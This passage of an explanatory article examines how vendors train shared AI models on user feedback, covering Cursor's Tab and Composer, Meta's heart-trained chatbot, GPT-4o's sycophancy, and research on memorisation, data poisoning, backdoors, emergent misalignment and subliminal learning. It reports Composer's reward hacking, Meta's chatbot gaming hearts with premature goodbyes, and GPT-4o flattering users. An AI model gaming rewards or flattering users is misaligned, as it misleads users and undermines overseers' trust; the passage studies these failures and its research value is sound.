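- σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

The loss falls when the model favours *a* over *b* more strongly than the frozen copy did.

A shopper asks the shoe shop's chat window where her parcel is. Suppose the model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time. She gets answer *a*, which asks for her order number, and clicks thumbs-up. Someone else asked the same question, got answer *b*, which tells people to check their email, and clicked thumbs-down, so the vendor can pair the two answers. Let *d* be the logarithm of π(*a* | *x*)/π(*b* | *x*). It starts at 0 because the answers are equally likely. For the frozen copy it stays at 0, so the loss is −log σ(*βd*), which starts at 0.693.

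With *β* = 0.1, the slope of the loss at *d* = 0 is −0.05. Each training step changes *d* by the slope times a step size, in the direction that lowers the loss. A step size of 4, far larger than a real one, raises *d* to 0.2. The probability of answer *a* is σ(*d*), so it rises from 50% to about 55%, and the loss falls to 0.683. A second step with the same step size raises the probability to about 60%.

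In a real model, *d* depends on weights that also affect answers to other questions and for other shops, so the bicycle shop's model may also start asking for order numbers more often. Real models also have far more than two possible answers, and the loss depends only on the gap between *a* and *b*, so both could become less likely while a third answer becomes more likely.

A thumbs-up on a single answer comes without a second answer to compare it with. The vendor can look for one, or use a method such as KTO, which learns from single ratings. Reward models often learn from pairs too. Meta's helpfulness reward model uses a loss of the same form, the Bradley–Terry loss, with the model's scores for the two answers in place of the terms in *β*.

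The fourth method, reinforcement learning on live behaviour, scores each answer by what users do. Cursor has described this in unusual detail for two of its models, Tab and Composer.

All of these methods except imitation reduce a judgment to a choice or a number and lose the reason behind it. Newer methods try to recover the reason from what the user writes next. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) works out how the model would have answered if it had already seen the user's next message, and trains the model towards that answer. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) turns error messages and other text from real use into written lessons, which further training builds into the weights. Both preserve much more of the customer's information. If a shopper writes "no, this shop allows thirty days", a thumbs-down would show only that something was wrong,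 but these methods could teach the model the correct number of days.

### Cursor Tab

Tab, the feature in the opening example, predicts what a programmer will do next and, if it is confident enough, shows a suggestion that she can accept by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains it on the results.

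Their simplified version gives an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its average reward by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's length and on jumps to other places in the code.

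For each suggestion, the training program calculates which small change to the weights would have made it more likely. It multiplies that change by the reward and averages the results over many suggestions. A rejection has a negative reward, which reverses the change. In the simplified scheme, the shoe shop's refusal becomes a reward of −0.25 and makes the sixty-day line slightly less likely in code that resembles the shop's. The calculation requires the shop's code but doesn't use the thirty that the programmer typed.

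This calculation is correct only for suggestions from the model being trained, so after each update Cursor must give the new version to users and see how they respond before it can update the model again. At the time of the post, a full cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor's customers were therefore testing a series of intermediate models, each shaped by the clicks of the previous version's users.

The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative and cover the same amount of typing, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The gain came from leaving out suggestions that people did not want, which helps anyone who finds them distracting but is not the same as writing better code.

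Cursor could instead have used a separate model to filter suggestions, as GitHub Copilot did. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that Copilot's filter was a small model with eleven inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. When the filter's score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. A filter affects only whether other customers see a suggestion, but Cursor changed the model that writes the suggestions, so one group's clicks can also affect their content.

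An accept-or-reject signal also depends on what the vendor counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open imitation of the Tab system that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user was simply interrupted. RLinf had too few real users, so it had a language model grade the code instead. A small model's average score on the test set rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, which shows that the training loop works but not that feedback from real users would have produced the same gain.

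### Composer and its loopholes

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs. It reads files, runs commands and edits code at the user's request. Companies usually train such models in simulated coding environments. The main lesson *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) draws is that training should closely match the target work. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so they also train on real users.

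Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of the model. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, calculates new weights and tests the result, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases the new version. A cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day.

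The shoe shop's contribution becomes hard to trace at the weight update, when the program combines adjustments from a huge number of interactions. No weight in the result is specific to the shop or labeled with its name. Because the signal is noisy, Cursor needs large batches to make any progress, which should normally keep one customer's share small. The tests that follow check for general declines, so they could miss a change that harms only one firm's unusual code.

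Cursor reports testing Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions over the same period. Code that Composer wrote was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error and does not say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. At best, the test measured the combined effect of all contributors.

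Live feedback may not explain every Composer model's behaviour. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, and credits harder simulated tasks and written hints placed where the model went wrong. It does not mention training on users' live responses.

Live training also gave Composer new opportunities for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. Cursor describes two cases.

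In the first, Cursor discarded any record in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, such as the one that reads files. A failed task could earn a negative reward, but a task with an invalid command earned nothing, so training pushed Composer towards issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad outcomes.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not lose reward for code it had not written. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Questions are often the right response to a vague request, but this reward did not discourage asking too many. Without a correction, Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate in its monitoring and changed the reward.

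Both problems came from Cursor's decisions about which records to discard and which actions to score, not from bad customer data. Because of those decisions, ordinary use trained the model to behave in the wrong way. When Composer asked a user a pointless question, it was because of how Cursor had scored other people's sessions.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, but argue that it also makes it harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to finish their work and notice when the model doesn't help, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". On this view, live training should expose a flaw sooner than a simulation would.

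The argument is plausible for failures that users can see, but Cursor gives no figures for how long either problem lasted or how soon it would have surfaced in a simulation. Cursor also credits its own monitoring, not users' complaints, with catching the second problem, and monitoring works in simulations too. While training Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, Cursor's engineers caught the model recovering a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache instead of working out how to write it, and they didn't need to give the model to customers to find this. The case for real users also holds only if, as Jackson and colleagues state, the reward "truly captures what users want".

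### Meta's hearts

At Meta, users rewarded chatbot behavior that gamed the training rewards. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot in the same way, except that the weight on this prediction was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three also learned from rewards for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and safety, weighted 0.3.

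The researchers randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each. Because the first version was trained without the heart predictions, the comparison comes close to the with-and-without test that defines a cross-customer effect. However, it measures the combined effect of all the hearts in the pool rather than one person's, and the people affected were consumers, not businesses.

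Hearts became 9.7% more common with the smaller weight and 28% more common with the larger. The starting rate was about one heart per thousand answers, so the larger gain is about 28 extra hearts per hundred thousand. That gain was far too large to be chance. The evidence for the smaller gain is much weaker, since its 95% confidence interval reaches almost to zero.

The chatbot also changed in ways nobody had directly asked for. It became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and by 16% with the larger. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down proper refusals because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart.

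Users often put a heart on friendly goodbyes, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the first version to 2.0% and 2.8% in the other two. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the most heavily trained version kept wishing them a fantastic day and saying goodbye.

The version with the most obvious gaming also got the most hearts from real users, and the researchers recognised the problem when they read its conversations. Cursor could reply that Meta relied on a fixed model of past reactions, whereas Composer receives new ones every few hours. That might help, but a user annoyed by an early goodbye may leave without registering a complaint that the model could learn from. OpenAI had a related problem when thumbs-up data helped make GPT-4o too flattering. People can also send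 misleading feedback on purpose.

Meta's study shows another way that one user's feedback could affect other users. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts users gave. The researchers propose using this score to block any new version likely to get fewer hearts. Feedback could then influence which version the vendor releases to everyone, even if the vendor never trained the chatbot on that feedback.

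### Is user feedback too noisy?

Cursor and Meta both show that training on feedback can improve what the feedback measures, but people disagree about whether it makes a model better in general.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) make the sceptical case in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They searched two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, for feedback in users' messages, such as a correction, a rephrased request or "Great job!". Feedback was common, appearing in more than half of the later user messages in longer conversations. But praise was rare, and users in LMSYS sometimes praised a model for breaking its safety rules. A vendor that rewarded whatever users praised would also have rewarded those violations.

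Liu and colleagues then trained two small models to imitate a stronger model's answers. The stronger model rewrote answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or starting from scratch. Training one of the small models, Vicuna, on answers based on WildChat complaints raised its score on MT-Bench, a test with short questions, from 6.09 to 6.86. Answers written from scratch for randomly chosen conversations raised it only to 6.19. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, Vicuna's score fell from 26.0 to 23.4 with the complaints and rose to 28.7 without them. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Training directly on positive and negative labels with KTO also gave mixed results.

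Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, whose earlier work Liu and colleagues had built on, replied the following year. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), they argue that the feedback is useful but that the usual tests don't detect this. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard questions, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail, then asked models to repair the answers with and without feedback. Feedback raised a larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and a smaller one's from 42.7% to 77.9%. With complaints from real conversations, the larger model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%.

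They also had another language model judge which repair in each pair was better. It often chose the one made without feedback, even when only the one made with feedback had fixed the error. For the larger model's repairs of real conversations, the judge picked the correct one in just 34% of such cases. It seemed to favor improvements in style. Liu and colleagues had also used language models to score their results, so they may have missed some of the benefit of feedback.

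This is a good reason to distrust the judges, but it does not settle the dispute. On the planted errors, human checkers largely agreed with the automatic verdict on whether a repair had worked. On the real conversations they agreed only weakly, with a score of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic verdict also depended on whether the new answer addressed the user's complaint, which favors a model that has read the complaint. More importantly, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the models revise answers on the spot and did not train them, though they expect the result to carry over to training. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* provides more direct evidence. It reports that training on WildChat conversations improved results on standard benchmarks with no loss of other abilities.

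The disagreement also depends on what counts as feedback. The planted-error experiments mostly used comments that explained how to fix the mistake. When the comments indicated only that something was wrong, roughly as a thumbs-down does, the gain shrank to 3.4 percentage points for the larger model and 10.3 for the smaller. Vendors collect many more clicks than explanations, and they need the extra volume to compensate for how little detail each click provides.

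Noise in feedback does not protect other customers, because feedback that fails to improve a model can still change it, as the lower WildBench scores illustrate. Accurate feedback can also cause problems if it suits only the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge which real complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it accepted only 47.9% of them. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That correction is right for the user but would be wrong as a rule for all pasta recipes. Similarly, the shoe shop's thirty days may not suit the bicycle shop.

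A vendor can filter out such feedback before training the shared model, or use it only for a private fine-tune. Cursor says it is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, which could let the shoe shop have its thirty days without applying them to anyone else.

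## How one contributor can change everyone's model

If the vendor trains the shared model on the shoe shop's conversations, the data could affect the bicycle shop in three ways. The model could reproduce a passage of the shoe shop's text. It could learn one fact or habit, such as the thirty-day limit, and apply it elsewhere. Or its general behaviour could change, even on subjects the shoe shop never mentioned.

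Researchers have produced all of these effects in experiments, mostly on small models. The amount of data they needed ranged from ten copies of a phone number to a quarter of a training set. One customer among millions could therefore cause some of these effects but not others.

### Text that the model can reproduce

Researchers usually count a passage as memorised if a model completes it almost word for word when given the words before it. That test can mislead, because a good model can often guess how a line of code ends. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) at Google therefore compared each completion with one from a control model that had not trained on the passages. They counted a passage as memorised only if the trained model's completion differed from the original by no more than a tenth and the control model's differed by more.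 This test applies the definition of a cross-customer effect to a single passage, by comparing a model trained with the data to one trained without it.

The researchers used about 3,500 Python programs written by another model. A small Gemini model trained directly on the programs, by imitation, memorised 17.6% of them. When the same programs were used only to train a reward model, the main model memorised 0.9%. A reward model passes on little more than one number per answer, so hardly any text reaches the main model. Direct preference learning did not give this protection. Two other small Google models, trained with a method closely related to DPO, memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the programs. A customer worried about its text resurfacing should therefore ask whether the vendor trains on customer data and which method it uses.

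Later training on ratings does not reliably erase what a model has memorised. In one experiment, a model that had memorised 319 programs by imitation could still reproduce between 43% and 47% of them after further training with reinforcement learning.

A model is also much more likely to reproduce a secret when its training data contains many copies of it. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted secrets (email addresses and phone numbers) in the training data of four models with one to two billion weights. They then gave each model the text that came before a secret and checked whether it produced the secret. In one test they kept the same fifty secrets and changed only the number of copies. Google's Gemma-2-2B produced none of the secrets with one copy of each, 36% with five copies, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty.

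The threshold varied between models. In a wider comparison, a Llama model produced 64% of the secrets that appeared ten times. Gemma-3-1B produced almost none of those, but 62% of the secrets that appeared fifty times. Statistical scores that can detect whether a model trained on a secret were poor at predicting which secrets it would produce, so a vendor has to attempt extraction to find out what its model will reproduce. Noor and colleagues extracted nothing after training with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to each update, but those models were less accurate.

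Commercial models are much larger, so they probably memorise more. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that memorisation increases with model size. It also reports that memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies of a text in the training data, and that models seldom memorise text that rarely appears. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that larger models can memorise a text after fewer repetitions.

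Chat models seldom reproduce their training text in standard tests, because their makers have trained them to behave as assistants. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) explains that further fine-tuning can undo this. A researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface, and the altered version produced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. OpenAI did not serve that version to the public. But a vendor that trains a shared model on customer data and also sells private fine-tunes of it could, in principle, let one customer extract another's text.

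Removing personal details gives a business only partial protection. Noor and colleagues planted the kind of information a privacy filter looks for, but most of the programs that Google's models memorised contained no personal details. Pappu and colleagues point out that such examples "could contain proprietary or institutional knowledge". For the shoe shop, this might be its rule for deciding which wholesale buyers get a discount.

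Ordinary use of a support chatbot can also create the repetition that leads to memorisation. If a thousand shoppers ask Fin about wholesale discounts and it retrieves the same help article each time, that article could enter the training data a thousand times unless the vendor removes duplicates. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* cites a comparison in which models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on data without them.

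### A particular fact or habit

A model can also learn what a customer tells it without repeating the customer's words. This could happen by accident, as with the thirty-day limit, but most of the evidence comes from experiments on poisoning, where someone deliberately supplies misleading data. These experiments give a rough idea of how few examples can be enough to change a model, but attackers choose examples for their effect, so it would normally take more from an honest customer.

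*FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of how user feedback can be used to attack coding assistants. The researchers built two test systems from published components. One looked up past users' corrections and showed them to the model as examples, while the other kept training its model on corrections. By submitting harmful corrections, the researchers got both systems to suggest dangerous code to other users. The lookup system's weights did not change, so a vendor can pass one customer's feedback on to another without ever training on it.

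Sun's attackers could write the corrected code themselves, but users of a chat service can often only rate the model's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ratings alone could teach a model something false.

The first experiment assumed an attacker who could write directly into the training data. The researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which contained falsehoods about invented things, such as an animal that does not exist. After training, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on a short general-knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a routine check would have missed the change. These results show how much this kind of training can teach a model, but an ordinary user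 cannot write directly into the training data.

In the more realistic version, the attacker chose only the requests and the ratings. The attacker sent requests that the model might answer either truthfully or falsely, then rated the false answers up and the true ones down. The researchers first checked that models do produce the false answers often enough, then simulated the resulting logs rather than attacking a real service.

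| Attacker controls | False content | Poisoned examples | Chosen in multiple choice | Given in open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Invented facts | 200 of 2,000 | 97% | 93% |
| Requests and ratings | Invented facts | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65%, depending on the request; 5% before | Model kept its earlier answers |
| Requests and ratings | Financial news | 200 of 2,000 | 81%; 34% before | Model kept its earlier answers |
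| Requests and ratings | Financial news | 100, plus 10,000 ordinary examples | 73% | – |
| Requests and ratings | Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Requests and ratings | False facts | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |

Each multiple-choice question had only two options, so a model that guessed would pick the false one half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore means the model had become unsure of the truth, but it is weak evidence that the model had adopted the falsehood. The results of 65%, 73% and 81% are stronger evidence. On open questions, which are closer to real use, the false facts mostly did not take hold, even when 2,000 of the 5,000 ratings were poisoned.

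It was much easier to teach the model to write insecure code. After only 200 poisoned ratings, 60% of its open-ended answers left out a check that a website is genuine. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model produce something it already can more often than to make it contradict what it has learned. If so, customers' habits should spread more easily than their factual mistakes. For example, a support model has already learned that some shops allow thirty days for returns and others sixty, so feedback would only have to make it give one of those answers more often.

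The training method also made a difference. When the researchers repeated the test on invented facts with DPO, the false option gained 11% in multiple choice relative to the original model and appeared in 5% of open answers. This effect looks much weaker than the one with KTO, though the researchers call the two comparable.

For customers of a shared model, the most important result is that 10,000 ordinary examples did not cancel the effect of a hundred poisoned ratings. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in every training set. These documents taught the model to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, a kind of hidden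 trigger called a backdoor.

It took 250 documents to create the backdoor at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The team saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. With Llama-3.1-8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor that switched off the model's refusals.

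A trigger phrase rarely appears in ordinary text, so a model learns almost nothing from clean data about how to respond to it. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about common questions, on which a model has plenty of other training data. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened one of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive the full training a vendor does before releasing a model.

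### A change in general behaviour

Training on one narrow subject can change how a model behaves on others. Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance could also cause it (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and would be harder for a vendor to filter out.

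The effect can occur without the model imitating bad answers. Wang's team also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The grader returned only a score, but this model too became misaligned in general. User ratings could have a similar effect if users often reward advice that is wrong but sounds good.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters, or personas, that a model learns to imitate from its early training text, such as villains and people who give sarcastic advice. Such characters make bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens the internal patterns that represent them, and the model takes on their other behaviour too. When the researchers artificially strengthened one of these patterns in the original GPT-4o, the model began to give malicious answers. Weakening the pattern in misaligned models improved their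 behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination.

Causing misalignment this way takes much more bad data than planting a backdoor. Wang's team mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice was bad, but for code the share had to reach 75%. The internal pattern for a "toxic persona" became more active at 5%, before any misaligned answers appeared. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. In a model trained on bad code, fewer than 200 examples of secure code removed nearly all of it, and correct health advice worked almost as well.

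One honest customer is therefore unlikely to turn a shared model malicious. It would have to supply a large part of the training data, and other customers' good data would probably undo the damage. Every training set in the experiment was the same size, so the results can't show whether the share or the number of bad examples matters more. A fault shared across many customers' data, or one in the vendor's own scoring, is a more realistic danger. Models that Wang's team rewarded for cheating on real programming tasks became more deceptive, though not malicious in general. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but uneven across questions, so a vendor's tests could also miss a partial change.

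A careful reader could find the bad advice in those training sets, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that shows no visible sign of it. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy often starts naming cats as its favourite animal. The effect also occurs when the first model writes code instead of numbers.

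*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activity in a consistent direction, which slightly alters the numbers it picks. When the copy learns to pick the same numbers, its activity shifts in the same direction, and it picks up the preference for cats. The trait passes mainly between models that started out the same, because a different model represents cats differently and would not gain the preference by imitating the numbers.

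Customer logs share some features of this experiment. They consist largely of answers that the vendor's own model wrote under the customer's instructions. Suppose the shoe shop tells the model in its chat window to promote expensive boots whenever it can. That instruction still applies when a shopper only wants to track a parcel. If the vendor trains the next version to imitate those answers, the new version might promote expensive products a little more for everybody, even if the vendor first deleted every mention of boots from the answers. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which used customer logs.

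There are good reasons to doubt that it would happen. The experiments on open models mostly used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues also saw it only with low-rank training of this kind. The effect also depended on the surrounding text. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving model, one copy answered "wolf" 50% of the time when given the same standing instructions as in training, but only 13% of the time when given none, compared with a normal rate of 9%. Each business customer writes its own instructions, so a trait that the model picked up under the shoe shop's instructions might not appear under the bicycle shop's.

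But the question is not settled. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not fully disclose how that service trains models. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) produced the effect without LoRA by training only the part of the model that turns pieces of text into numbers. This worked even in some models that had shown no effect under the usual method.

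Hu and colleagues also showed that hidden traits can pass between different models. They selected the examples that best fitted a trait, such as flattery, from a public collection of real preference data. Models trained on this selection acquired the trait, even though nobody had written the examples to teach it. A vendor that chooses which customers' feedback to use could pass on a preference in the same way without meaning to. Hu and colleagues detect such traits by searching for the instruction that would best explain the data. On the lists of numbers, this method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts.

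### From small models to commercial ones

Most of these experiments used models with between one and thirteen billion weights, and many used LoRA. Commercial models are usually far larger, and their makers train them in several stages on much more varied data, so the exact thresholds will not carry over. We cannot tell from these experiments whether ten copies of a phone number, or 250 bad documents, would be safe for a particular vendor's model.

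The general patterns are more likely to hold. Larger models memorise more, so memorisation results from small models probably understate what a large model could retain, though not necessarily what it would reveal to a user. Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion weights and found no sign that backdoors become harder to create as models grow. Emergent misalignment has appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini. But in those experiments the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model entirely on data they chose, whereas a vendor mixes data from many customers and tests the result before releasing it.

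Vendors may also have defences that outsiders can't examine, as Hillel and colleagues acknowledge. They could limit how many ratings they use from one account, reject code that fails a security scan or look for unusual clusters of feedback. Meta's trial with hearts is still the evidence closest to normal commercial conditions, but it can't show what one person contributed.

### Is one customer too small to matter?

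A customer's influence on a shared model depends largely on what the other customers' data is about. If the model learns from a million customers, each does not necessarily have about a millionth of the influence.

Suppose a vendor trains once through *N* examples in batches of *B*. After each batch, it moves the weights by a step size *η* times the average adjustment that the examples in the batch call for. Each example then contributes *η*/*B* times its own adjustment. Let *k* of the examples come from the shoe shop and push the model's answer to some question in one direction, each with strength *c*. The other *N* − *k* examples push it the opposite way with an average strength of *r*. The total movement is roughly

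movement ≈ (*η*/*B*) × [ *kc* − (*N* − *k*)*r* ]

The formula is a simplification, because the strengths change during training and real training programs rescale their steps, but it shows when dilution works. If nobody else's data bears on the question, *r* is zero and *N* disappears from the formula. Adding a million conversations about parcels would then not cancel any of the shop's influence on an answer about something else. Hillel and colleagues explain their own result in much the same way, saying that the poisoned examples all push in one direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns other things and doesn't counter that push.

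However, even weak opposing effects add up. 10,000 ordinary examples would cancel out 100 poisoned ones if each ordinary example had, on average, just a hundredth of a poisoned one's effect, in the opposite direction. Dilution should therefore work well for common tasks. Thousands of shops answer questions about late parcels, so if the shoe shop's staff reward an odd answer, the other shops' feedback will outweigh theirs.

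Large batches also reduce a single contributor's influence. If a vendor doubles both its data and its batch size but keeps the same step size, it makes the same number of updates, and the shop's influence halves along with its share of the data. Cursor needs large batches, which should have this effect unless it uses larger steps to compensate.

Filters can protect customers when other customers' data can't dilute a single contributor's influence. Atlassian discards phrases that are not common across customers, which removes the material on which one contributor would have the most influence. But a model that learns only from common material will stay poor at unusual work.

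Repetition makes dilution less reliable. A shop that handles fifty chats a day produces 250 in a working week, as many as there were documents in Souly's experiment. Most of those chats would be about different things, so they wouldn't push the model in one direction, but they might if the same help article or automated reply appeared in all of them. A very large customer, or a company that runs the same script in hundreds of branches, could have this effect without intending to.

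Far fewer people may contribute to a signal than there are customers, because some customers opt out and ratings can be as rare as hearts were at Meta. The people who give feedback may also be atypical. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. If a vendor trains mainly on positive ratings, a small, unusual group could influence the model far more than its share of users would suggest.

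One honest customer is most likely to affect the model on rare topics. Suppose the shoe shop is one of only three businesses on the service that sell orthopaedic shoes, and its staff always correct the chatbot to say that customers can't return a shoe once a technician has adjusted it. Few other conversations cover that question, so most of what the model learns about it from customers could come from the shop's corrections. The bicycle shop would probably never notice, but the other two sellers of orthopaedic shoes, the shop's closest competitors, could find the chatbot refusing returns that they accept.

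## Cases in which one group's data changed what others received

Most of the effects described so far come from experiments. A few public cases show something similar in products people were using, but they differ in who supplied the data and in how strong the evidence is for the connection. Only one involves competing businesses, and the shared system in that case recommends rents rather than generating text.

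### Ratings and flattery in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had trained it partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, but the update reached people whether or not they had rated an answer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million and attributed the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback.

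Within days, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, meaning what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

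An example with invented scores shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Someone asks ChatGPT to assess a weak business plan. The main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering answer 0.7, while the ratings signal gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the ratings signal has a share *s* of the total weight, the scores are:

- candid answer: (1 − *s*) × 1.0 + *s* × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8*s*
- flattering answer: (1 − *s*) × 0.7 + *s* × 0.8 = 0.7 + 0.1*s*

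The candid answer wins as long as *s* is below one third. If a change raises *s* from 0 to 0.2, the candid answer still wins, so a test of that change alone would show no problem. A second change of the same size raises *s* to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 0.74 to 0.68.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some expert testers reported that the new version "felt" slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted those users over its testers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

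The trial with users also had a weakness. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the kind of feedback OpenAI had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please people who click ratings would do well in such a trial, as Meta's most heavily trained chatbot did when measured by hearts.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the full release, OpenAI had decided that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before a release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds to block it, even when the metrics are good.

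The evidence that ratings caused the flattery is OpenAI's own cautious judgment that feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. OpenAI does not report comparing the update with the same update trained without the ratings. Meta made that comparison for hearts in its experiment, which is therefore better evidence about cause, but GPT-4o better illustrates what can happen in a full release. Neither case involves one business affecting another. OpenAI describes the ratings only as data from ChatGPT, and the people who supplied them belonged to the same population that received the updated model.

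### Goblins from a discontinued personality

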